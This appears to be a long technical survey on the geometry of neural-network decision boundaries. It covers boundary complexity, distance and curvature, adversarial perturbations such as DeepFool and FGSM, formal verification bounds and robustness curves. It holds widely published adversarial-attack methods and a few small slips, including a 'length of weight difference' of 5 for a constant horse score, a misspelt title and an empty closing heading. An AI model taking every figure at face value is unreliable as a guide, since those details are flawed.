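*Stemma* (2026) uses real four-choice exam questions to compare a source model with another model that may derive from it. For each question, the source model's ranking of the answers assigns each answer to one of four regions on a plot. Each model's answer scores give it a position on the plot, and the method measures how often the two models' choices fall in the same region. The regions divide the space of answer scores, so the plot doesn't show how either model would respond to a slightly different question.

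### Inputs generated between two classes

A line between two images with different labels must cross the boundary somewhere. Repeated halving finds a crossing by labeling the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating. This fails to find the boundary between two chosen classes if a midpoint gets the label of a third.

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that such failures are common. When they paired CIFAR-10 automobiles and birds at random, halving reached the automobile–bird boundary for only 12% of pairs with a ResNet classifier and 14% with GoogleNet. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbour of the other class in the network's internal feature space raised these figures to 14% for ResNet and 38% for GoogleNet.

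DeepDIG creates better starting points using autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their inputs. The first autoencoder turns an automobile into a similar image that the classifier labels as a bird. The second alters that image until the classifier labels it as an automobile again. The two resulting images are on opposite sides of the boundary and usually close together. DeepDIG then repeatedly halves the gap between them until the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001. The method succeeded for 71% of pairs with ResNet and 74% with GoogleNet.

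DeepDIG's generated images are also meant to resemble real ones, and the researchers judged this resemblance by eye. On a dataset of clothing, random pairing gave overlays of trousers and pullovers, while DeepDIG gave images that looked like ordinary garments. Its CIFAR-10 images were recognisable but had lost their colours. DeepDIG therefore samples the part of the boundary that its autoencoders can reach, which may not be the part closest to real photographs.

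Karimi and colleagues use the boundary points to measure how winding the boundary is. They draw a straight line between two of these points and count how often the label changes along it. A line can cross a flat boundary at most once, so frequent changes indicate a more complicated shape.

### The volume of the boundary

The surface area of the boundary within a region is another measure of the boundary's complexity. Area is hard to measure directly in thousands of dimensions, but researchers can estimate the volume of a thin tube around the boundary, made up of all points within a small distance ε of it. A formula published by Hermann Weyl in 1939 implies that, for a smooth boundary with area A, this volume is approximately 2εA.

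In the two-cloud example, the vertical boundary has a length of 10 inside a 10-by-10 square centred on the origin. The strip within 0.1 of the boundary has an area of 2, so it contains 2% of points drawn uniformly from the square. A winding boundary twice as long would have about 4% of the points within 0.1 of it.

Burfitt and colleagues estimate this share for neural networks. They draw 100,000 random points from a region and apply the fast gradient sign method to each, which shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. They set ε between 0.0003 and 0.003, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The estimate is the share of points whose label changes. Its sampling error is at most about 0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of dimensions. But the attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the method tends to underestimate the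 share.

Burfitt and colleagues propose three regions to sample from. Bvol covers the entire input space. They omitted its results because the measurements were noisy. The attack also works poorly far from the data, where the gradients it relies on can vanish. TrainBvol covers small cubes around the training images. In most experiments each pixel could vary by up to 0.2, so the sampled points are training images with a lot of random noise. LAdvBvol covers similar cubes around 10,000 boundary points, which they found by bisection along lines between training images of different classes.

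They describe TrainBvol as a measure of global complexity and LAdvBvol as a measure of local complexity. Under Zheng and colleagues' definitions, the opposite labels would fit better, because TrainBvol averages over the surroundings of individual images, while LAdvBvol concerns the boundary between classes.

The method also mixes two norms. Weyl's formula uses ℓ₂ distance, but the attack limits the ℓ∞ length. For a flat boundary perpendicular to a vector w, the ℓ₂ distance is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the ℓ∞ distance. If w points in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, this ratio is almost always close to 44, so switching norms only rescales the volume. Burfitt and colleagues make this argument, but their formula omits a factor of √n and gives a ratio of about 0.8, which is impossible because an ℓ₂ length is never smaller than the ℓ∞ length of the same perturbation. The error doesn't affect comparisons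 if the ratio is the same for every network. But a network that relies on only a few pixels would have a much lower ratio, so its volume would not be comparable with the others.

In the main experiment, the researchers raised the dropout rate in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each setting. Dropout randomly switches off a fraction of a network's units at each training step. The table shows the results for convolutional networks.

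| Dataset and training method | Dropout with the highest accuracy | Dropout with the lowest TrainBvol | LAdvBvol as dropout rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | Highest rate tested | Highest rate tested | Rises |
| MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | 0.3 | Generally rises |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3 to 0.4 | About 0.3 | Rises slightly |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | Levels off from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises slightly, with much noise |

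The results support a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which describes boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks. TrainBvol is lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best accuracy. LAdvBvol tends to rise with dropout even while accuracy is improving, so the more accurate networks often have more boundary between the classes. In most of these experiments, the researchers also trained the networks for longer at higher dropout rates, so dropout may not be the only cause of the changes.

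In fully connected networks, the relationship of accuracy to TrainBvol and LAdvBvol varied with the dataset and the training method. On MNIST, accuracy and TrainBvol were both best near a dropout rate of 0.1, but as dropout increased, LAdvBvol fell under SGD and rose under Adam. On Fashion-MNIST, TrainBvol kept falling as dropout increased, and accuracy peaked where LAdvBvol was highest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had three noisy peaks, each near a minimum of LAdvBvol.

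Burfitt and colleagues point out that the best accuracy always coincides with a turning point in one of the two volumes. This is weak evidence of a connection, because two noisy curves will often have a maximum or minimum near the accuracy peak by chance.

### Agreement near the boundary

Two closely related models agree on most inputs far from the boundary, so their overall agreement can be high even if they often differ close to it. Lee and colleagues therefore measure disagreement only on inputs with low logit margins. They want to find out whether a trained network can be split into smaller parts, one for each class, without changing its behaviour near the boundary.

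Their procedure, SAVED, makes a copy of the network for each class and turns it into a component that separates that class from all the others. It then learns which half of the component's units to remove, using inputs that include points very close to the boundary. The researchers generate these points with an adversarial attack followed by bisection. The decomposed model predicts the class whose component gives the highest score. To evaluate it, the researchers take the 20% of inputs with the smallest logit margins under the original model and count how often the two models disagree on them.

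They tested a small version of the language model BERT on two datasets and set 10% as the highest acceptable disagreement. Disagreement was 5.21% on DBPedia-14, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, and 21.25% on AG News, which sorts news stories into four. If the models agreed on all the other inputs, an ordinary test would show overall disagreement of only 1.0% on DBPedia-14 and 4.3% on AG News.

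On DBPedia-14, disagreement varied widely across individual components, from 0.0165 for the best class to 0.5072 for the worst, which is about chance level. The median was 0.0675. The decomposed model still performed well because its prediction depends on all 14 scores, so other components can compensate for a poor one. On AG News, all four components had disagreement between 0.18 and 0.31. Lee and colleagues suggest that each boundary has to cover more varied material when there are fewer classes, but they caution that the datasets also differ in subject and vocabulary.

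Low disagreement near the boundary doesn't by itself show that a decomposition has succeeded. Wanda, an existing method for removing weights, had a disagreement of only 0.0097 on DBPedia-14, but it had produced nearly identical copies of one network, with some components sharing 99.4% of their structure. Lee and colleagues found no setting that gave both distinct components and acceptable disagreement for the image classifiers they tested.

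Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit margin is only a proxy for distance to the boundary, but they don't check how well the two correspond in these BERT models. Their statistical bound adds 0.0115 to the DBPedia-14 figure for sampling error, but it doesn't account for low-margin inputs that are far from the boundary or high-margin inputs that are close to it. The 20% cutoff is also relative, so if a model is confident about nearly everything in a dataset, even the lowest fifth may include inputs with large margins. The gap between 0.0521 and 0.2125 could therefore partly reflect differences in how close the selected inputs are to each model's boundary.

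### Whether decision regions are connected

None of these measurements shows whether all the inputs with the same label form a single connected region or many separate ones. A region is connected if a continuous path can join any two of its points without leaving it.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this in 2017 on CaffeNet, an early network for classifying ImageNet photographs. Their algorithm first tries a straight path between two images with the same label. If the path leaves the region with that label, the algorithm takes the midpoint and, if the midpoint is outside the region, moves it back in with the smallest perturbation it can find. It then repeats the process between that point and each of the two images. Finally, it checks the path by classifying sample points along it.

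The experiment covered 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images came from the validation set. In the second, one image was a photograph of something else, altered so that the network gave it the same label as the other image. In the third, one image was random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair. It even connected an image of noise that the network labelled as a puma to a real photograph with that label.

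The regions were connected but not convex, so a straight line between two points in a region could leave it. About 80% of random blends of two images with the same label kept that label, but blends of five or more images usually did not.

Two regions that are separate on a plane can be connected outside it, just as a straight cut across a horseshoe meets the metal in two places. The many separate regions that Somepalli and colleagues counted therefore need not be a contradiction. Their count describes how complicated the boundary looks on a slice and can't establish that a region is disconnected. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports that fine-tuned text classifiers organise their inputs into modular, non-convex regions, but it examined the models' internal feature space, so it doesn't establish whether regions are connected in input space either.

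Fawzi and colleagues tested one network, and they checked only sample points along each path, so they could have missed a brief crossing into another region. Their experiment would also miss isolated regions too small for any of the sampled images to fall into. The result is still good evidence that most inputs with the same label belong to one large region.

### Robustness at every possible input

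Verification can cover even those pockets because it considers all possible inputs instead of a sample. The property it proves must still exempt inputs right next to the boundary, because a small change to such an input can always change its label.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require robustness only for inputs classified with a minimum confidence, measured as the logit margin. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class if no allowed perturbation changes the label of any input that it assigns to the class with a confidence of at least δ. The task is to find the smallest such δ.

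In the two-cloud example, perturbations of length up to 0.1 put inputs within 0.1 of the line at risk. At that distance, the classifier trained with cross-entropy has a score of 0.4 and the one trained with squared error has a score of about 0.2. These scores are their thresholds, δ. Both classifiers have the same boundary and are equally robust, so a lower δ doesn't by itself indicate a more robust network.

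Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the most confidently classified input whose label a perturbation can still change. Any such input it finds gives a lower bound on the confidence threshold above which no label can be changed. VHAGaR also expresses the search as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, and a solver gives an upper bound by proving that no such input exists above a certain confidence. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between the two bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier.

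One test of VHAGaR used images of handwritten digits with a 3-by-3 pixel square blacked out at the centre. VHAGaR found the exact confidence above which this can't change the network's answer from 2 to 3. Methods that sampled inputs gave only about a third of that value, so they missed examples in which the network was much more confident and still changed its answer. Over all the experiments, VHAGaR's lower bound was 9.2 times as high as the bound from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times as high as the bound from sampling random inputs.

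The guarantee also covers images that look like static, because nobody has a formal definition of a meaningful image that would exclude them. A few such images can therefore determine the threshold for the whole network. If that threshold is higher than the network's confidence on every real photograph, the guarantee is still true but doesn't apply to any of them.

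## Distance to the boundary and its shape around one input

Boundary distance is the solution to a minimisation problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it for an input x with predicted label k(x) as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x),

where r can be any perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed a stricter version. They required every pixel value of the altered image to stay between 0 and 1, and they chose the new label in advance. Solving their version for each of the other labels and keeping the shortest answer gives the distance to the boundary within the space of valid images.

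Strictly speaking, no closest input with a different label exists, because there is always another one slightly nearer the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, therefore look for the closest point on the boundary itself, where the two highest scores tie, and call it the closest flip point. This doesn't change the measured distance.

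Szegedy and colleagues note that computing the exact distance to the boundary is hard in general. A search can stop at the crossing point nearest the input within one neighbourhood and miss a closer one in a completely different direction.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary between its predicted class and another class is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The boundary distance is the smallest of these values across all other classes. The table shows the calculation for the input (2, 1), which the classifier labels as a cat.

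| Class | Score | Score at (2, 1) | Gap to cat | Length of weight difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3x₁ + 4x₂ | 10 | – | – | – |
| Dog | 2x₁ + 4x₂ | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Horse | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The boundary with horse is closer than the boundary with dog, even though dog has the second-highest score. The cat score falls quickly relative to the horse score as the input moves toward their boundary, so the gap of 5 between them closes over a distance of 1. The smallest perturbation that reaches it is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the input to (1.4, 0.2), where cat and horse both score 5 and dog scores 3.6. The logit margin at (2, 1) is 2 and involves only cat and dog, so it does not show that horse is the nearest class.

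Under the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor for horse is the ℓ₁ length of the weight difference, 3 + 4 = 7. The distance is then 5/7, or about 0.71, and the smallest perturbation lowers both input elements by that amount.

### Repeating the linear calculation on a network

DeepFool applies this calculation to a network one step at a time. At the current point, it replaces each score difference with its linear approximation, which needs only the difference's value and gradient. It then moves to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries and repeats until the network's label changes. Because the steps tend to end on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses.

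When the boundary is curved, a single linear approximation can underestimate the distance to it, and repeating the approximation can lead to a boundary point that isn't the closest one. Suppose the score is x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, which is positive outside an ellipse and negative inside, and the input is (3, 2). The score there is 21 and the gradient is (6, 16), which has a length of 17.1, so the first linear approximation puts the boundary at a distance of 21/17.1 = 1.23. Moving that far against the gradient leads to (2.57, 0.85), still well outside the ellipse. Repeating the step leads to (2.18, 0.34), (1.98, 0.21) and finally (1.96, 0.20), which is on the boundary to two decimal places and 2.08 from the input. The closest point on the ellipse is near (1.73, 0.51), at a distance of 1.96.

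The single linear estimate is 37% too short, and DeepFool's result is 6% too long. Each DeepFool step is the best for the current approximation, but the approximation changes from step to step and the path drifts to one side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

The DeepFool paper reports the size of each perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image vector. The average was 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and 0.023 for NIN, a CIFAR-10 classifier. The method of Szegedy and colleagues gave 0.024 on NIN and took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

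The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), gave a much larger figure of 0.12. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the DeepFool experiment used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Images close to the boundary therefore received a much larger perturbation than they needed.

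Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured the error of a single linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. Their 12-layer network separates ships from planes with 84% accuracy, using 200 numbers that summarise each image. The small input makes the minimisation easier, and several different solvers almost always found the same flip point. For images less than 0.01 from the boundary, the linear estimate was too short by a factor of about two. For more distant images, the factor reached 20 or more.

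The direction of the linear estimate was much more accurate than its length. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed that direction until the label changed, the distance averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. But for 7% of the images, the path left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. It is therefore worth checking where the label actually changes before reporting a distance estimated from gradients alone.

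### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the boundary distance. If a perturbation of length 0.03 changes the label, the distance is at most 0.03. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded.

Many attacks search for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed length, and its length can be a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran such an attack, with a limit of 0.5, on an image of a ship. It returned a perturbation of length 0.494, although the closest flip point was 0.178 away. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so the same attack could not succeed on it.

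Formal verification gives a lower bound on the distance, because a verifier that proves the label constant for all perturbations up to ε shows that the boundary is at least ε away. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use complete verifiers, which always reach a correct yes or no given enough time and memory. They split the set of allowed perturbations into smaller parts and try to rule out a change of label in each. Verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, the common units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

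Bosman and colleagues run a binary search over values of ε to turn the verifier's yes-or-no answers into a distance. If the verifier proves an image safe at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, the boundary distance is between the two. They record 0.003 as the image's critical ε, the largest perturbation size they could prove safe. They do this only for images that the network labels correctly.

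The search can also test two values of ε at once. Proving the larger value safe also proves the smaller one safe, so the program can then cancel the query for the smaller value. Even with this shortcut, each image took about three and a half hours of processor time on average, using small networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

The gap between the bounds measures uncertainty about the true distance, not robustness. Suppose the bounds are 0.010 and 0.030 for an image on one network, and 0.015 and 0.016 for the same image on another. The first network could be more robust on that image, with a true distance of 0.029, or less robust, with a true distance of 0.011. Narrowing the gap requires a better attack, a faster verifier or more time.

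Bosman and colleagues report these gaps for several networks, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. In the table, adversarial training means training on images that an attack has altered to make the current version of the network misclassify them. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs. An image counts as unresolved if the verifier ran out of time or memory on at least one value of ε between the image's two bounds.

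| Network | Training | Test images left unresolved | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected | Standard | 4.9% | 0.002 |
| MNIST, small fully connected | Adversarial | 35.1% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | Standard | 78% | 0.016 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | Adversarial | 100% | 0.036 |
| GTSRB, large fully connected | Standard | 62.9% | 0.010 |
| GTSRB, large fully connected | Adversarial | 84.6% | 0.029 |

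For the small MNIST network, the gap is close to the spacing of the search grid, 0.002, so the distances are nearly exact. For the adversarially trained traffic-sign network, the average gap is almost as large as the perturbations used in training (8/255, or about 0.031), so the lower bounds for such a network give little information about where its boundary is. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier failed to answer any query for 30% of the test images after standard training and for 62% after one form of adversarial training.

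### How the safe distance varies between inputs

Bosman and colleagues calculated the critical ε for up to 100 training images and 100 test images on each of 12 small, fully connected MNIST networks, precisely enough to compare individual images.

They found that changing the perturbation size can reverse the ranking of two networks. At ε = 0.012, which many studies use, one network was provably robust on all of the training images it had classified correctly, and another was robust on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. The first network had no images very close to the boundary, but most were only moderately far from it. The second had a few images close to the boundary and many that were much farther away. An average distance or the robust accuracy at a single ε would hide this difference. The full distribution of distances gives the robust share at every ε, as does a curve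 of accuracy under worst-case perturbations.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail of large values that raises the average, so a low percentile describes the most fragile inputs better than the average does. For example, if the median is 0.040 and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is 0.045, but one input in twenty has a distance below 0.018.

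The evidence for the log-normal shape is fairly weak. A test failed to reject that shape, but with about 100 images per network, it would miss small departures. The test did reject the shape for many of the networks in the later experiments, which had adversarial training or convolutional layers. More usefully, the distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, so the boundary was evidently not much farther from the training images.

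Fragility also depends partly on the network. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between the critical values of the same images averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. For one pair, it was 0.13 on test images. Inputs that are fragile for one network are therefore not reliably fragile for another.

Adversarial training increased distances to the boundary across almost the whole distribution in the fully connected MNIST networks, including for images that were already far from it. For the larger networks, the size of any improvement is uncertain because of the unresolved queries.

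### Curvature

Boundary distance measures only how far an input is from the closest point on the boundary. The distance in other directions depends on the boundary's shape.

The shortest perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, because otherwise moving its endpoint slightly along the boundary would shorten it. Suppose the closest boundary point is at a distance of 1 from the input. If the boundary is flat, a straight path at 60 degrees to the shortest one reaches it at a distance of 2. If the boundary curls around the input along a circle of radius 2, the same path reaches it at 1.30. If it curls away from the input along a circle of the same radius, the path misses it.

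Curvature is one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle, so it is 0.5 in the second case. By convention it is positive when the boundary curls around the input and negative when it curls away. A surface can curve differently in different directions, as a saddle does. Each boundary point of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures, measured along perpendicular directions that include those of highest and lowest curvature.

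Fawzi and colleagues calculated these curvatures near each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks. Most were close to zero, so the boundary was nearly flat in most directions. The rest were both positive and negative, with a bias towards negative values. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) focused on directions with positive curvature. They proved that if the boundary curves around most inputs along the same set of directions, a single small perturbation can change the label of most inputs. The two results are compatible because a boundary can have negative curvature on average and still curve around the input in a few directions.

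Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be one divided by the radius. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, the correct value is 0.1, but a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of about 150,000. As printed, that formula works only if the gradient has length one. Fawzi and colleagues print the same formula, so their curvature values are reliable only if their code first rescaled the gradient to length one.

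A second formula, published by Poole and colleagues in 2016, does rescale it. In the sphere tests, its average error always equals 1/(nR) for n dimensions and radius R. Combining n − 1 correct curvatures with one extra zero, for the direction perpendicular to the surface, would give the same error. The extra zero has little effect in 3,072 dimensions, so the correction undermines earlier work less than the size of the first error suggests.

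### Searching for the boundary in many directions

Paiton and colleagues also studied how the boundary surrounds an image. They used two copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. One had standard training on CIFAR-10, and the other had adversarial training on perturbations of ℓ₂ length 0.5. They chose 100 test images, ten from each class, that both networks labelled correctly.

For each image, an optimiser first searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label and kept every pixel in the valid range. It then repeatedly searched for the shortest such perturbation at right angles to all the previous ones, until it had 50 directions. The objective combined the perturbation's length with a term that rewarded a wrong prediction, and a binary search set the balance between the two.

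If the boundary were a single flat surface and the search were perfect, no second perpendicular direction would reach it, just as moving up or down never reaches the vertical boundary in the two-cloud example. Finding the boundary nearby in many perpendicular directions therefore suggests that it curves around the image, or that the boundaries with several other classes are close.

Paiton and colleagues report accuracies at different perturbation lengths. Dividing these by each network's clean accuracy gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the boundary was within a given ℓ₂ distance.

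| Distance | Standard training, 1st direction | Standard training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, would change each colour value by only slightly more than one of its 256 levels. For 89 of the 100 images, the network with standard training had a boundary within that distance even along the tenth direction. The distance to the boundary continued to grow slowly up to the fiftieth direction, with most of the increase in the first few.

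Adversarial training pushed the boundary several times farther away. The median distance along the first direction was between 0.1 and 0.25 after standard training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. For 28 images, however, the boundary was still within 0.5, the size of perturbation that the network had trained against.

The boundary might still have been far away between these directions, as the edge of a star is between its inner corners. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the first few directions and used a binary search to find the boundary along each one. They repeated this with more of the 50 directions each time. The distance to the boundary along the random directions also grew smoothly, though in some less common cases the boundary was much farther away. This variation was smaller after adversarial training.

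These distances exclude random directions in which the boundary was outside the range of valid pixel values. Paiton and colleagues left out up to 60% of directions for the network with standard training and up to 40% for the other for this reason. A distant boundary is more likely to be outside the valid range, so the remaining sample probably makes the boundary look closer than it is. On MNIST, where most pixels are already almost black or white, the boundary was outside the range in 90% of the directions in a six-dimensional space for the network with standard training.

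To measure curvature, the researchers used 50 images and the first ten directions for each. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, so its curvature is zero on the pieces and undefined at the creases. The researchers therefore trained versions with ELU units, which bend smoothly and had little effect on accuracy.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The average tended to be negative after standard training, which agrees with the bias that Fawzi and colleagues reported. Curvature was stronger within subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces. It was also stronger at boundary points close to a test image than at those on the path between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, especially close to the images.

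After adversarial training, the 50 directions around an image also usually led to a wider variety of nearby classes, though birds and ships were exceptions. For deer, the entropy of the nearby labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose from 1.41 to 1.98. In a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, entropy rose for only six of the ten classes, so this effect is less consistent than the changes in distance and curvature.

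All the distances in this study are upper bounds, since they come from an attack rather than a proof. The search is also greedy, so an error in the first direction affects all the later ones. If the first direction is 30 degrees away from the true shortest path, even a flat boundary will have a second crossing at right angles to the first and only 1.7 times as far away as the first. Some of the later directions could therefore result from search errors rather than the boundary's shape. The separate curvature measurements make it unlikely that search errors explain the whole result.

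The sample is also small. Paiton and colleagues trained only one network of each kind for CIFAR-10, although repeated training on MNIST gave similar results. Both datasets consist of small images in ten classes, and the 100 CIFAR-10 images were all ones the networks classified correctly. It is not yet known whether networks for large photographs have boundaries of the same shape.

### Pockets, protrusions and broad regions

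Researchers have long disagreed about the shape of the regions that contain adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described these regions as low-probability "pockets". They suggested that adversarial examples might be scattered like the rational numbers, which can be found arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a randomly chosen number is almost never rational.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes the analogy concrete with a classifier that should recognise positive numbers but misclassifies every rational number. Testing it on random numbers would almost never reveal an error, even though every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The paper then raises the question of why a deep network would learn such a strange rule.

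A standard network can't follow that rule exactly, because its scores are continuous. If a wrong class has the strictly highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that point. Adversarial examples therefore occupy regions with nonzero volume, and the disagreement is about how large and wide those regions are.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the regions containing adversarial examples are broad. If a linear classifier has n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the score changes by about 3, even though no single input has changed noticeably. These small changes add up even though a linear classifier's boundary is flat.

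Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues support this explanation. A logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s has a flat boundary and an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raises the error rate to 99%. They also moved a digit image in the worst direction for a neural network, and the wrong label persisted over a long stretch. This would not happen if the wrong labels occurred only in tiny pockets.

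Paiton and colleagues extend this evidence from one direction to 50 at a time. A thin spike reaching towards an image would bring the boundary close in only one direction. Paiton and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict the idea of isolated adversarial examples and the idea of sharp protrusions, which they attribute to Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*.

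The conflict with Yu and colleagues is smaller than that suggests. They say that an attack on a natural image reaches the boundary with any chosen class in very few steps, but that only a small share of all directions lead to a nearby boundary. Their ImageNet experiments support the first property, and the second fits the long-known finding that random noise rarely changes a network's label. Neither property requires a spike, because a flat boundary close to an image has both. In thousands of dimensions, almost every direction runs nearly parallel to such a boundary.

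The 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues searched are also a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space. A random perturbation typically has only about 13% of its length within a given 50-dimensional subspace. The boundary can therefore be close throughout the subspace they searched and still be far away in most of the directions that random noise would take.

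## Accuracy as perturbations grow

An accuracy curve plots a classifier's accuracy against the size of the perturbations to its inputs. It starts at the clean accuracy, and its fall summarises how the classifier behaves near those inputs. The curve depends heavily on the type of perturbation. A network can keep nearly all its accuracy under random noise but lose most of it under worst-case perturbations a twentieth the size.

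### How to measure a curve

The experimenter chooses a type of perturbation, such as blanking random pixels, and a series of sizes, such as masking ratios of 0, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. At each size, they perturb every test input, classify it and record the accuracy. Random perturbations need several draws per input, because one mask may cover a cat's face and the next the wall behind it. With 1,000 images and ten draws at each of the four nonzero sizes, the accuracy curve takes 41,000 predictions, including 1,000 for the unmasked images.

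To compare two models, the experimenter gives both the same perturbed inputs and also records how often they agree. Recording how often each model keeps the label it gave the unaltered input is useful too, because this rate reflects label changes that cancel out in the accuracy.

Averaging over the draws gives the expected accuracy under a random perturbation. Some studies instead count an input as correct only if the classifier is correct on every draw, so the result depends on the number of draws. An image with a 1% chance of being misclassified on each draw passes ten draws about 90% of the time and almost never passes 2,000. Draws around the same image resemble each other, so error bars should be based on the number of images rather than the number of predictions.

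To measure a worst-case curve, the experimenter uses an attack instead of random draws. They can run the attack separately at each perturbation size, or use one that searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each input and compute the whole curve from those sizes.

Measuring these curves doesn't require access to a network's internals if the perturbations are random. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) uses only the network's outputs and tracks mean squared error instead of accuracy.

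### The worst-case curve and boundary distance

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of perturbation size instead of reporting it at a single size. As Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, point out, such a curve describes how the distances from the inputs to the decision boundary are distributed. A correctly labelled input with a boundary distance of 0.3 counts as correct for every perturbation size below 0.3 and as an error for every size above it. Robust accuracy at size ε is therefore

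ρ(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ > ε],

where dᵢ is the boundary distance of input i if the classifier labels it correctly and zero if it doesn't. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this formula with distances from attacks. An attack can only overestimate a distance, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy, into two parts:

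robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. For any classifier, the robust error equals the natural error plus the boundary error. This is because a misclassified input counts as a robust error at every perturbation size, while a correctly classified input counts as one only if it lies within ε of the boundary.

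In the two-cloud example, each centre is two standard deviations from the boundary, so robust accuracy at size ε is Φ(2 − ε), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The last column gives accuracy under Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is the size in the first column.

| Size | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy | Accuracy under random noise |
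|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 81.4% |

The decomposition helps explain why a model's robust error changes with training. Suppose robust error at some ε rises from 30% to 34%, while clean error rises from 10% to 14%. Boundary error is 20% both times, so the increase in robust error comes entirely from worse class separation.

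Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the two parts conflict. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but every point is within ε of a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has no boundary, and its clean and robust errors are both 50%.

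### Comparing and summarising curves

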